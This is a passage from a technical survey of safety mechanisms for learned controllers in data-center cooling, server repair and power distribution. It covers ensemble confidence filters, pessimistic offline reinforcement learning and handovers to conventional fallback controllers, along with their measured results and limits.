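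The system ran for more than 2,000 hours during 2024 and never broke the 25 °C limit for the air supplied to the servers. That is only about 12 weeks of operation, so rare dangerous conditions may not have arisen.

The researchers compared methods in a small test room with 22 servers because the safety of the rival methods was not assured enough to run them in the commercial rooms. Each controller ran for six hours at each of three loads, with a stricter temperature limit of 22 °C. Conservative Q-learning used relatively little energy but exceeded the limit, while the new method stayed within it. Conservative Q-learning is conservative in how it estimates future reward. If the reward combines energy and temperature in one number, a controller that estimates this number cautiously can still let the room overheat slightly.

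The commercial system limits sudden mistakes by sending the units the average of the policy's latest five outputs, so a single wild output has only a fifth of the effect it would otherwise have. The averaging also slows correct responses to an emergency, which take 20 minutes to reach full strength.

### Testing actions in a digital twin

*Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) adds a check before each action reaches the plant. DCVerse keeps a collection of trained controllers and updates a digital twin of the data center from live sensor readings. The twin simulates each proposed action and replaces any unsafe action with the nearest safe one. An engineer may then approve the action, change it or choose a cautious fallback controller.

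The best controller used 4.09% less energy than a conventional rule-based strategy and stayed within the temperature and humidity limits. Zhang and colleagues measured this saving in the twin, not in the data center. The twin's average error for total cooling power was 1.86%, nearly half the saving, although some of that error would affect both strategies equally and cancel out. The researchers calibrated the twin with historical data, so its accuracy in ordinary conditions doesn't show how well it would predict an action's effects on a 42 °C day. The twin's physical equations should help in that heat, provided they include limits such as the chillers' maximum output.

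Zhang and colleagues base part of their theoretical argument on MOReL's pessimistic model, which guarantees that

real total reward ≥ predicted total reward − 2RD/(1 − γ) − 2γRα/(1 − γ)²

Here R is the largest reward per step and γ is the discount. D, between 0 and 1, measures how much the plant's starting states differ from those assumed in the model, and α, also between 0 and 1, is the model's largest error in predicting the next state. In the pump example, with R = 6, γ = 0.9, D = 0 and α = 0.01, the guarantee subtracts 10.8 from a prediction of at most 60. With the commercial cooling controller's discount of 0.99, the same 1% error subtracts 1,188 from a prediction of at most 600. The guaranteed minimum is then negative, which is no help in a plant where every step earns a positive reward, because the total is already known to be positive.

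### Rare repairs in HardwareDx

*HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports inflated estimates in a different task, choosing repairs for faulty AI servers at Google. One version of the system predicts how likely each repair is to make the machine pass its next test. These predictions can be unreasonably high for rarely tried repairs. For example, a repair that worked both times it was tried may look better than one that worked in 280 of 400 cases. Wrongly recorded repairs make the problem worse. These estimates aren't computed from one another as Q values are, but choosing the repair with the highest estimate still favors repairs whose estimates are too high.

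The program therefore also predicts how likely technicians would be to try each repair in that situation. It removes repairs below a threshold and picks the remaining one with the highest predicted chance of success. If no repair passes the threshold, it recommends no action. Wen and colleagues want to avoid both wasted work and hardware damage from unusual actions, such as swapping high-voltage parts in the wrong power state.

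In 63% of 941 past repair histories, this version chose the repair that had finally fixed the machine, compared with 56% for the existing rules. HardwareDx also cut average repair time by 16% to 18% in live trials, but this is not evidence for the filter because the trials used a different version, which identifies faulty parts and then follows a fixed repair plan.

### When every action is unfamiliar

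Pessimism works by comparing actions with strong evidence to actions with weak evidence in the same state. For the 42 °C day, the cooling plant's records contain no evidence about any action. If a method responds by subtracting 30 from every estimate, values of 70, 66 and 58 become 40, 36 and 28, and the controller picks the same action as before.

Conservative Q-learning doesn't make even that subtraction at 42 °C. It computes both averages in its penalty over recorded states, so training never applies the penalty there, and the values are ordinary extrapolation. A network that proposes actions resembling the recorded ones also has to extrapolate, because the records contain no action for that state. MOReL's guarantee fails as well. If the plant starts in states entirely outside those the model assumed, D is 1, and in the pump example the guarantee subtracts 120 from a prediction of at most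 60. MOReL's halt exists only in training, so the real plant keeps running and the network still returns an action.

Pessimism can even make the controller avoid the right action. The plant never needed all its chillers at full power below 30 °C, so that setting doesn't appear in the records. It is probably the best setting on the hottest day, but a controller trained to stay close to the records has learned to avoid it.

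Of these systems, HardwareDx comes closest to abstaining, since it can recommend taking no action. Doing nothing is reasonable for a server that is already offline, and the case goes to an expert after a set number of failed repairs. In a cooling plant or a power grid, leaving the settings alone is itself an action and may be harmful. The filter also depends on a network's estimate of what technicians would do, which could be wrong for a new kind of fault.

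Greater caution can also make a controller perform worse in familiar states. If low pump speed actually gave a reward of 7 per step, its total value would be 70, but the pessimistic controller would get only 60. Retraining on newer logs would not help, because the cautious controller would never have tried low speed either. Zhan and colleagues found that giving more weight to estimated value, within reason, could save more energy in the server rooms. DeepThermal's designers found no single best setting for their filters. In tests on a simulated running robot, a looser filter on the simulator's output worked better when the records were varied, and a stricter one worked better otherwise.

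Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, try to reduce excessive pessimism by using several consecutive recorded rewards before relying on an estimate. In the pump example, an estimate that is 10 too high makes an ordinary target 9 too high, but a target that first uses three recorded rewards only 7.3 too high. Their method outperformed existing single-step methods on standard benchmarks. It makes fuller use of the recorded sequences, but these still contain no data from a 42 °C day.

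DeepThermal and the commercial cooling controller were both due to be retrained every few months, which suits slow wear but not a sudden change. *DCoPilot* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a 40-day test in which the servers or temperature limits changed twice. Controllers trained for one specification missed the required temperature range by up to 4 °C during several days of retraining. DCoPilot, which immediately generates a new controller from a description of the change, kept violations near zero. It interpolates within a range of specifications covered in advance, so somebody has to know what changed and whether the new specification lies within that range.

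There is little field evidence on any of this, and *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that evidence from deployment lags behind the algorithms. The simplest improvement may be to keep using, during operation, quantities that pessimistic training already computes. For example, DeepThermal's density estimate could score the plant's current state and the recommended action every 20 to 30 seconds, and a low score could trigger a warning beside the red and yellow numbers. Like other coverage measures, this score would probably flag the 42 °C day but could miss a clogged valve. Engineers would also have to choose a threshold and decide what should run the plant when the score falls below it.

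## Google's data-center cooling and its confidence filter

Google's cooling controller estimates its uncertainty at every decision and discards low-confidence actions. Conventional rules can take over the plant if something goes wrong. The controller has also run real plants, which is unusual. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* classified 28 control studies, of which 18 used only simulation and five reached physical hardware or a production data center.

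### From recommendations to direct control

The work began when Gao (2014), in *Machine Learning Applications for Data Center Optimization*, trained a neural network on operating records to forecast power usage effectiveness (PUE), a building's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. At a PUE of 1.1, where cooling and other overhead add 10% to the computers' consumption, the network's average error was about 0.4%.

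By 2016, Google and its sister company DeepMind, an AI laboratory, were using such forecasts to recommend settings. One ensemble predicted the future PUE. Two more predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour so that the program could reject settings likely to break a limit. Operators vetted the recommendations and carried them out by hand. After a test in a live data center, Google reported a 40% cut in cooling energy and a 15% cut in PUE overhead, the part of the PUE above 1.

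Later accounts sometimes inflate these figures. Data Centre Magazine (2026) describes a 15% improvement in PUE itself, across all of Google's data centers. But Google's average PUE in 2016 was 1.12, according to Electronics Cooling (2018), another trade magazine. Cutting that by 15% would give 0.95, which would mean the whole building used less energy than the computers inside it.

The operators told the developers that the recommendations took too much effort to carry out. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the next version, which controls the cooling directly in several data centers. Every five minutes, a program in the cloud takes readings from thousands of sensors, predicts the effects of different combinations of settings, and sends the combination it chooses to the plant.

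Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms. The program estimates its uncertainty about each action and discards low-confidence actions. It checks its choice against limits the operators set, and the on-site control system then checks it against its own limits. Software monitors the plant for breaches and keeps the cloud and the plant in constant communication. After a breach, the plant switches automatically to a neutral state, with a smooth transfer. Conventional rules serve as the fallback controller, and operators can override the program at any time.

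The designers also limited the controller to a narrower operating range than it could have used, accepting smaller savings, and planned to widen the range later. This keeps the controller's settings close to familiar ones, but it doesn't affect the weather or the heat from the computers, so a 42 °C day would be just as unfamiliar.

Over nine months, the improvement in cooling efficiency rose from 12% to about 30%, compared with the period before AI control. Gamble and Gao attribute the rise to more training data, which grew from roughly 12 million examples to over 80 million. But each point on their graph is an average over the previous twelve months. If the early averages included months before direct control began, part of the rise came from those months dropping out of the average. For example, a year at 12% followed by nine months at a constant 36% would also take the average from 12%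 to 30% without any further learning.

One operator was impressed that the program had learned to use winter weather to produce colder water than normal, which saved energy. A filter that blocked every unusual action would have prevented this.

### What Google has not published

The 2018 post does not report the confidence threshold, the number of alarms or handovers to the conventional rules, or any failures. Readers therefore cannot tell how often the filter removed actions or how often, if ever, the rules took over. The savings are averages, which could hide a few bad hours.

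A DeepMind patent suggests how such a filter could work. In *Optimizing data center controls using neural networks*, Evans, Gao and colleagues (2020) propose adding a multiple of the ensemble's disagreement to each setting's predicted PUE, then choosing the setting with the lowest total. They don't state the multiple. They filed the patent in January 2017, before direct control began, and it covers possible designs, so what Google installed may differ.

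In the patent, disagreement about efficiency lowers a setting's rank, but some setting always ranks first. According to the post, the controller instead eliminates low-confidence actions. This can leave no actions to choose from, which is a clear reason for the plant to fall back on its rules.

*Data Center Cooling using Model-predictive Control* (Lu, Ryu and colleagues, 2018), a paper by Google researchers, describes a related program that learned within a few hours to regulate temperature and airflow on a server floor. The most detailed account of the confidence filter comes from a later project outside Google's data centers.

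### How BCOOLER chooses its settings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes BCOOLER. DeepMind and Google tested it with the building-equipment company Trane at a university's chiller plant and at a complex with a shopping center, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. The researchers call BCOOLER's core algorithm "similar" to the one in Google's data centers. BCOOLER's task was harder because it controlled several chillers and demand changed as people came and went.

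Every five minutes, BCOOLER takes 50 measurements and generates up to 100,000 combinations of 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps. Every combination satisfies 59 fixed limits on the settings. Ten neural networks then each predict 25 quantities for every combination. One is energy use over the next 15 minutes, and the other 24, such as the temperature of the chilled water, must stay within limits.

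For each quantity, the program computes the mean μ of the ten predictions and their standard deviation σ, which measures how widely they spread. It discards a combination if any of the 24 quantities has

μ + α × σ > limit

The number α sets how strict the filter is, and Luo and colleagues used 1. Suppose the water must stay at or below 45 °F (about 7 °C). A combination predicted at 44 ± 0.5 °F gives 44.5 °F and passes. One predicted at 43.5 ± 2 °F gives 45.5 °F, so the program discards it even though its mean is lower.

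The program then ranks the remaining combinations by predicted energy use, again adding α × σ. In an invented example with two settings and α = 1, the scores are:

| Setting | Predicted power | Score in normal operation | Score during exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 ± 5 kW | 405 | 395 |
| B | 380 ± 30 kW | 410 | 350 |

In normal operation the program chooses the option with the lowest score, which is A, even though B's mean is 20 kW lower. It would choose B if α were below 0.8.

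In 5% of decisions, or about 14 a day, the program explores. It subtracts the spread instead of adding it, then chooses at random, with better odds for lower scores. If the scores are in kilowatts, the published settings give B a 61% chance of being chosen. The networks' disagreement about B now counts in its favor, because trying B would provide data that the networks lack. If B turns out to use 420 kW, the next day's retraining includes that result. In both modes, the program applies the same check on the 24 limits before ranking the options.

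When every action is unfamiliar, the energy ranking has the same weakness as other pessimistic methods, because an equal penalty on every setting leaves the order unchanged. The check against the limits can still reject every setting, because the limits stay fixed. Suppose that on a 42 °C day the networks predict a chilled-water temperature of 43 ± 3 °F whatever the settings. Every combination then fails because 46 °F is over the limit, and BCOOLER returns control to the plant's ordinary rules. BCOOLER in effect abstains, but only if the networks disagree.

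### Savings in the live tests

At each site, BCOOLER and Trane's rule-based controller ran the plant on alternate days for three months. Luo and colleagues excluded the first two hours after each switch, to keep one controller's effects out of the other's results. They also compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other.

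These savings are smaller than Google's 30%, but the evidence for them is stronger because both controllers ran in the same weeks. Engineers had also tuned Trane's rules before the test, which made them harder to beat. BCOOLER stayed within its limits most of the time, about as often as the rules did.

BCOOLER saved the most energy in cool weather with low loads. On hotter days with high loads, the equipment ran close to full capacity, which probably left the program fewer useful choices. The tests took place between the warm and cool seasons, so they provide little evidence of how it performs in extreme heat, when a wrong setting would do the most harm.

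### Networks that ignored the settings

Early versions of BCOOLER's networks had a serious fault. When the engineers changed a setting in the input, the predicted energy use often stayed the same. The training data included less than a year of records from the rule-based controller, which had kept many settings the same throughout. The networks could predict energy use well from the weather and the load alone, so their error on the records was low despite the fault.

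A confidence filter can't catch this fault. If all ten networks ignore the number of chillers, they might predict 400 ± 5 kW for one chiller and 400 ± 5 kW for three. Both options then score 405, so the choice between them is arbitrary. The small spread shows only that the networks give similar estimates of the effect of the weather and the load, even though it looks like high confidence.

Luo and colleagues found the fault by testing whether the predictions responded to each setting as they should. They worked out the correct response from engineering knowledge and past data. In similar weather, for instance, two chillers used more power than one at a load of 200 tons (about 700 kW of cooling), but less at 800 tons (about 2,800 kW). They then took a record, changed only the number of chillers, and compared the change in the network's prediction with the change they expected.

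The researchers eventually had a few dozen such relationships and a large set of automatically generated tests. They combined the results into one score, the average of

|predicted change − expected change| ÷ typical size of the change

Suppose turning off a second chiller at low load should save 60 kW, and the typical size is 40 kW. A network whose output doesn't depend on the chillers predicts no saving and scores 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5. A network that predicts a saving of 50 kW scores (60 − 50) ÷ 40 = 0.25. This score became the main criterion for deploying a new model, ahead of ordinary prediction error.

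To fix the fault, the engineers cut the inputs from 176 available measurements to 50 and gave different groups of predictions their own parts of the network, each with only the relevant inputs. They accepted that this sometimes increased the ordinary prediction error. Even then, the networks didn't learn how the number of condenser water pumps affected energy use. They dealt with this by training only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, which included far more varied settings, even though there was about ten times as much data collected under the rules.

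A sensitivity test can cover only known relationships. If engineers take the expected change from past data, the test also applies only to conditions in those data. Physical knowledge can extend the test beyond those conditions. In the 42 °C example, an engineer who knows the chillers' maximum output could test whether the network's forecast stops rising at that level, and the network would fail.

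### Sensor drift and conflicting limits

The plants also changed over time. Chillers lose capacity over months or years as dirt and minerals build up, then recover suddenly after cleaning. Temperature readings drift, then jump when a technician recalibrates the sensors. Luo and colleagues noticed the drift by comparing the thermometer at a chiller's outlet with the one in the shared pipe. The two should read about the same when only one chiller is running.

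In one case the outlet thermometer read 2 °F higher than the one in the pipe, so BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47 °F when the water in the pipe needed to be 45 °F.

Recalibrating the outlet thermometer would turn this correction into an error. A setting of 47 °F would then produce 47 °F water, 2 °F above the limit. All ten networks would have learned the old difference from the same records, so they would probably still agree. Like the clogged valve, the recalibrated thermometer would change the effect of an action without making the readings look unusual. Luo and colleagues record a large jump after one recalibration, though they don't report that it caused a breach. The engineers retrained the networks every day on all the data, but each day added only about 300 examples, while each earlier month had contributed about 10,000.

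Some sensors were also stuck at one value, gave physically impossible readings, or used different units from the limits. A unit mismatch can disable a hard limit without any visible sign. Water at 15 °C (59 °F) is far too warm for a limit of 45 °F, but a program that compares only the numbers would accept it because 15 is less than 45. BCOOLER could fill a short gap in the readings with a recent value, and the patent suggests using an average. Both are reasonable for a brief gap, but if a thermometer stayed broken, an average would keep giving the networks an ordinary-looking temperature.

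The limits also caused trouble. Facility managers could easily recognize a violation but had never had to write down every limit in advance. At times the limits conflicted and ruled out every combination, so BCOOLER produced no action, which was easy to notice. Some limits also stopped BCOOLER from using settings that the ordinary rules used. This was less obvious, and the engineers discovered it by comparing the two controllers' decisions. They worked with Trane to relax those limits. A limit that nobody had written down would be harder to discover, because an action that violated it would pass every automatic check.

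### When all ten networks are wrong

The filter relies on the networks disagreeing where they are wrong. BCOOLER's ten networks had the same design and training data, and differed only in their starting coefficients and the order in which they received the data. The patent suggests varying them more, such as by using different designs or training each network on a different random sample of the records, although resampling can't add conditions missing from the records, such as hot days.

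In the curve-fitting experiment by Rocha and colleagues, the networks' disagreement outside the training range was only 9% of their error. At that ratio, α would have to be about 11 for the margin to cover the error. Settings A and B would then score 455 and 710, and the controller would almost always choose the settings where the networks disagreed least. The ratio in a real plant could be quite different, but α = 1 is enough only if the disagreement is about as large as the error.

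Even an accurate spread would leave a small margin at α = 1. If the prediction errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, a combination that only just passes has about a 16% chance of exceeding the limit. The search increases this risk because, among 100,000 combinations, those whose predictions are too optimistic are more likely to pass the check and rank first, just as the untried pump speed looked best in the offline example. The spread also leaves out aleatoric uncertainty, such as a sudden rise in demand when a crowd enters the shopping center.

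### What the surrounding limits add

Suppose all ten networks predict chilled water at 43 ± 0.2 °F, but the chosen settings actually produce 47 °F, above the 45 °F limit. The protections around BCOOLER would respond as follows:

| Protection | When it applies | Response to the shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits on settings | Before the action | None, if each setting is within its range |
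| Ensemble check on predicted temperature | Before the action | None, since 43.2 is below 45 |
| Safety checks in the building's own control system | Before the action | None, if they check only the settings |
| Monitoring of the measured temperature | After the water warms | Returns control to the rules once the breach exceeds a set tolerance |
| Human operator | At any time | Can switch BCOOLER off, if somebody notices |

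Only monitoring would reliably catch this error, but not until the water was too warm. Monitoring doesn't rely on predictions, so it works even when every network is wrong, provided the thermometer is accurate and the limit is correct. The ensemble check can act before any harm occurs, but only against errors that make the networks disagree.

The live tests don't show how much the ensemble check contributed, because Luo and colleagues didn't run versions of BCOOLER with parts removed. Each version would have needed a long trial in varied weather. How well BCOOLER kept to the limits could have depended largely on the ensemble check, or mostly on the fixed limits and the handwritten rule that decided how many chillers to run. It is also unclear how much the confidence estimates contributed in Google's data centers, where the narrow operating range may have kept the controller away from most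 of the states in which those estimates would matter.

Engineers could answer part of this from the operating logs, without a new trial. The program computes the mean and the spread for every combination it considers, so they could count how often it would have chosen differently with α = 0. They could also check how often the measured temperature exceeded μ + σ. If this happened much more than 16% of the time, the spread would understate the real errors. Neither the 2018 post nor the 2022 paper gives these figures.

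## A power distribution controller that hands over when its critics disagree

Google has not published how often its confidence filter returns a plant to conventional rules, or how much harm this prevents. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, 2026) gives both figures for a related design on a simulated distribution network, the part of the grid that carries electricity from a substation to homes and businesses. A learned controller runs the network until an ensemble's predictions of the effects of the controller's next action differ too much. A conventional optimizer then takes over.

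### The network and its controls

Zhang's main test network is a European low-voltage benchmark with 907 buses, 905 lines and one transformer. Zhang added 51 solar installations. The controller sets 102 small generators, 13 batteries, 10 capacitor banks (which support the voltage) and the transformer's tap, which raises or lowers the voltage of the whole network. In total, it sets 286 numbers for each hour of the day.

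The reward falls as the costs of bought electricity, generation and line losses rise. Violations count separately:

constraint cost = 1,000 × voltage error + 1,000 × overload

The voltage error is how far voltages fall outside their permitted range, as a fraction of normal voltage. The overload is the number of percentage points by which lines and transformers exceed their ratings. A voltage 0.01 too high therefore adds 10 to the constraint cost, while a line at 103% of its rating adds 3,000. With these published weights, the constraint cost mostly measures overloading. Zhang adds a further 1,000,000 if the simulator finds no solution to the power-flow equations.

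One neural network, the actor, picks the action. An ensemble of other networks, the critics, predicts the total future score after that action. The score is the reward minus a multiple of the constraint cost. The critics resemble the networks that estimate Q in offline RL, except that each predicts a distribution of possible scores instead of a single number.

### From predictions to two kinds of uncertainty

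Each critic describes its distribution by quantiles. The 0.9 quantile is the value that the score should stay below nine times out of ten. To get more predictions from each critic, Zhang runs it several times and switches off a small random share of its units each time, which is called dropout. In a second test network, five critics run four times each gave 20 distributions for every action.

The spread within the distributions gives the aleatoric uncertainty:

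aleatoric uncertainty = average of the variances within the individual distributions

For the epistemic uncertainty, the program first averages the distributions quantile by quantile. It then measures how far each distribution lies from this average one:

distance² = average over all quantiles of (predicted quantile − average quantile)²

epistemic uncertainty = average of distance² over all the distributions

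This is the 2-Wasserstein distance. Zhang adapted the split from *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), which proposed distance-based measures in response to criticism of the older ones.

In an invented example, two critics each predict three equally likely values for the future cost:

| Day | Critic A | Critic B | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, with changeable clouds | 60, 100, 140 | 62, 102, 142 | 1,067 | 1 |
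| Unfamiliar | 98, 100, 102 | 138, 140, 142 | 2.7 | 400 |

On the cloudy day the cost is hard to predict, but the critics agree on how uncertain it is. On the unfamiliar day each critic predicts a narrow range, but the two ranges are 40 apart. The controller should hand over only on the unfamiliar day.

In Zhang's tests, the aleatoric estimate rose as the simulated environment became noisier and the epistemic estimate rose in unfamiliar conditions, as they should. Zhang doesn't report whether each estimate stayed level when only the other should have changed. Estimates calculated with other formulas often rise and fall together. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) found rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.99 between the two on a large collection of photographs. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) cites evidence that epistemic estimates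 can also shrink as networks get larger, even when the gaps in their training data remain.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, show how splitting uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts can mislead a handover rule. They trained an ensemble of networks on a curve that oscillates rapidly in one region, with almost no noise there. All the networks missed the oscillations in a similar way, and their noise estimates included the resulting error. The ensemble's aleatoric estimate was therefore too high and its epistemic estimate low where its predictions were wrong. A rule that uses only the epistemic estimate would leave the learned controller in charge in such a state. Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds.

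Zhang's training rewards differences between the critics' average predictions to keep the critics from becoming too alike. This encourages their predictions to differ on the states in the training data, but it can't ensure that they differ where they are wrong.

### Exploring where the critics disagree

During training, the program also uses epistemic uncertainty as a bonus when it chooses actions. It adds the weighted uncertainty to the predicted score of each of several candidate actions and picks the one with the highest total, much as BCOOLER does in its exploratory decisions. The weight shrinks as training goes on.

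Zhang checked whether this broadened the controller's experience by sorting the visited states into coarse bins and counting the distinct bins. A bin counted as useful if the network stayed within its limits and the power-flow equations had a solution. Exploration guided by disagreement reached more bins than fixed random noise did, and a larger share of them were useful. Counting only visited bins excludes bins that are impossible to reach, but the useful share also excludes states outside the limits, where a controller needs practice too. If the simulator never generates a heat wave, the controller can't encounter one, whatever actions it chooses.

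### Setting the threshold

Every hour, the program computes the actor's action and the epistemic uncertainty about it. If the uncertainty reaches a threshold, the optimizer chooses the action instead. It uses a convex relaxation of the power-flow equations to search for the cheapest settings that satisfy that hour's limits.

To set the threshold, Zhang ran the learned policy and a reference policy from the same states, none of which came from the training data. Zhang classed a state as critical if the learned policy did much worse from it in constraint cost or reward. For the handover tests, the gap had to be more than three times what Zhang considered acceptable. Zhang then set the threshold so that a chosen share of the critical states, the tolerance, had uncertainty below it. With 100 critical states and a tolerance of 10%, the threshold lies near the tenth-lowest uncertainty, so about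 90 of them would trigger a handover. The procedure doesn't limit false alarms, so if many harmless states are as uncertain as the critical ones, they will trigger handovers too.

Whereas BCOOLER's filter needs a spread of the right size, Zhang's threshold works as long as the critics disagree more in harmful states than in harmless ones. This is an advantage because ensembles often get the size wrong. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) found that an independently trained ensemble modelling robot motion was 5.2 times overconfident in its long-range predictions. A range that should have contained the true value 68% of the time did so only 15% of the time.

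However, each threshold suits only one trained ensemble. Zhang calibrated every model separately because the models' raw uncertainties were not comparable. A controller retrained daily, like BCOOLER, might need a new threshold every day.

The 10% tolerance also applies only to future states that resemble the calibration states, and Zhang's all came from artificial changes to the daily curves of demand, solar output and price. If a faulty sensor makes the controller choose bad actions while the critics still agree, the share of misses could be far above 10%. In a robotics study, *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), calibrated alarms met their target for early detection in every certified run on familiar tasks, but in only 57% to 90% of runs on unfamiliar ones. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator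 Failures* (2026) calibrates only on normal runs, so its guarantee covers false alarms rather than misses. It warns that worn hardware or drifting sensors undermine that guarantee too.

Another option is to calibrate the disagreement threshold on deliberately invalid examples. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) generated 100,000 invalid combinations of state and action for each robot skill. The critics' disagreement was about ten times larger on these than on the training data, so the threshold was easy to set. Real unfamiliar states may be much harder to distinguish from the training data.

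### The unfamiliar conditions

Zhang tested several kinds of unfamiliar condition:

- False readings: random noise, or small changes by an attacker who either has access to the learned model or can only query it.
- Artificial stress days: demand surges, loss of solar power, price spikes, passing clouds, excess renewable power and steep evening rises in demand.
- Altered rhythms: demand and solar curves with a different shape over the day but a similar overall size.
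- Real data from other sources: London smart-meter readings, a US solar radiation database, and demand and solar records that Zhang had kept out of training.
- Mild variations: days produced by a generative network that had learned from ordinary ones.

None of these tests changes the network itself. Zhang's introduction lists corroded conductors and aging cables among the dangers, but no test raises a line's resistance or takes a line out of service. The study therefore gives no evidence about faults like the clogged valve, where the same action has a different effect. The London data changed only the timing of demand, because Zhang rescaled them to an ordinary daily total and kept each bus's usual share.

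### Detection scores for whole days

Zhang compared the critics' epistemic uncertainty with four simpler novelty detectors that use features computed by the actor network. Two of them, kernel density and a Gaussian mixture, are density estimates. The third, nearest-neighbor, uses the distance to the closest training states. The fourth, Mahalanobis distance, is the distance from the average state, adjusted for how much each feature usually varies and how the features vary together.

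| Detector | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 critics | 0.986 | 5.8% |
| 9 critics | 0.981 | 5.9% |
| 7 critics | 0.971 | 6.1% |
| 5 critics | 0.979 | 7.8% |
| Kernel density | 0.977 | 5.9% |
| Nearest neighbors | 0.976 | 6.0% |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.973 | 6.4% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.967 | 8.4% |

Eleven critics did best, by a narrow margin. Seven critics had a lower AUROC than kernel density. They also scored lower than five critics, probably by chance, since the seven-critic result varied by about 0.016 between repetitions. An engineer who wanted only a novelty alarm could use kernel density instead of the ensemble. If FPR95 here means the share of normal days that set off an alarm, even the best version would raise a false alarm on about 21 days in an ordinary year.

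These scores are for complete 24-hour days, so they don't measure how early a detector gives warning. If demand surges at 6 p.m., a detector can get a perfect score even if its output doesn't rise until 11 p.m. The handover rule could react sooner, because the critics' uncertainty is available before every action, but Zhang reports no detection delay. Hourly detection is also likely to be harder, since it would rely on one hour's output instead of a whole day's.

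The table also combines all the unfamiliar conditions. In the second test network, the critics' uncertainty rose strongly with heavy sensor noise and real data from elsewhere, but only slightly with altered rhythms and mild variations.

### Whether disagreement predicts damage

The critics have a clearer advantage in ranking unfamiliar days by harm. Zhang measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Epistemic uncertainty had a correlation of 0.61 with lost reward and 0.46 with extra constraint cost. The four simpler detectors had correlations between −0.22 and −0.16 with lost reward and between 0.04 and 0.11 with extra constraint cost.

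This is probably because the critics predict the score itself, so they disagree most where the unfamiliar part of a state affects the score. A density estimate reacts just as strongly to unfamiliar features that don't affect the score. The critics may disagree little on an unfamiliar but harmless day, such as a 42 °C day at a plant with spare chillers. Still, a correlation of 0.46 is moderate, so some days with low disagreement must have scored poorly.

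### What the handovers achieved

With a 10% tolerance for misses, the optimizer took over on 75.8% of the test days. This removed 94.0% of the learned policy's excess constraint cost in critical states and recovered 90.7% of its lost reward. With a 20% tolerance, the optimizer took over on 61.5% of days and removed 88.0% of the excess constraint cost.

The critics' uncertainty helped to choose the right days to hand over. Handing over 75.8% of days at random would leave, on average, at least 24% of the excess cost, whereas choosing them by the critics' uncertainty left 6%. At the higher tolerance, the corresponding figures are 38.5% and 12%.

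But the handovers are very frequent. The test days were probably mostly unfamiliar, and Zhang gives no handover rate for ordinary days. In another test, Zhang ranked unfamiliar days by uncertainty and assigned more and more of them to the optimizer, starting with the most uncertain. A live controller could not do this, because it would need the whole day's data in advance. The highest constraint costs kept falling as the optimizer's share grew. Judged by these costs alone, always using the optimizer would be the safest policy on unfamiliar days.

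The usual argument for a learned controller is speed. *Reinforcement Learning versus Optimization for Optimal Transmission Switching* (2026), a study of switching lines on a transmission grid, reports an average of 1.4 milliseconds per decision for the learned controller and 453 milliseconds for the optimizer. That difference hardly matters to a network that needs one decision an hour. Speed matters more in *Safely Mitigating Grid Imbalance* (Hussain, Farrokhabadi and Zareipour, 2026), where the controller acts every three minutes. The optimizer in that study needed 11 to 25 minutes to plan a day and often found no solution.

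Hussain and colleagues use a learned fallback. When a classifier predicts that a proposed action will break a voltage limit, a second learned policy supplies a replacement. The classifier doesn't check the replacement, so in an unfamiliar state the check and the fallback could fail together.

### Weaknesses of the optimizer

Zhang's optimizer doesn't extrapolate from training data, but it works from the same measurements as the learned controller. If an attacker falsifies the voltage readings, the critics may disagree and trigger a handover, but the optimizer will calculate the best action for a state the network isn't in. Zhang doesn't break down the handover results by type of condition, so it's unclear how well the optimizer coped with false readings.

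The optimizer also needs an accurate model of the network, as do the simulation checks that engineers use on transmission grids. Akter and Nazaripouya (2026), in *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation*, point out that such a model is hard to obtain because real distribution networks have few sensors and often change layout. Zhang's simulated tests don't include a case where the optimizer's model becomes out of date.

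Zhang also simplified the benchmark by splitting demand equally across the three supply phases. On real streets, one phase often carries more load than the others, and Hussain and colleagues warn that convex relaxations may then be inexact.

Finally, the optimizer plans only one hour ahead, so it counts the cost of charging a battery at night but not the later savings. A long handover could therefore leave the batteries empty for the evening peak. This can't have done much harm in Zhang's tests, since the handovers recovered most of the lost reward.

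### A fallback without a model

Saxena and Scheinker (2026) describe a contrasting design for a particle accelerator in *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems*. They simulated a section of the accelerator in which a learned controller sets the strengths of 22 magnets that focus the beam. Their fallback, bounded extremum seeking, needs no model. It varies all the magnets slightly, each at its own frequency, measures how the beam's quality responds, and adjusts the settings to improve that quality. It starts from the learned controller's recommendation, which saves time. The method still depends on accurate measurements, and with 22 magnets it can be slow or settle on a mediocre solution. A power network controller that acts once an hour could hardly run so many small trials.

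The switch depends only on how unfamiliar the beam profile is. A network compresses each profile from 16,000 numbers to three, which should each follow a standard bell curve around zero if the profile is familiar. The Mahalanobis distance is then the square root of the sum of their squares, so a profile compressed to (1, 2, 2) has a distance of 3. Familiar profiles had distances of roughly 2 to 4, and the distance rose to between 5 and 6 when one magnet was moved by up to a meter. The program calculated these distances from the beam profiles alone, without receiving the magnet's position. Saxena and Scheinker did not set a threshold, and they left testing the complete system for later.

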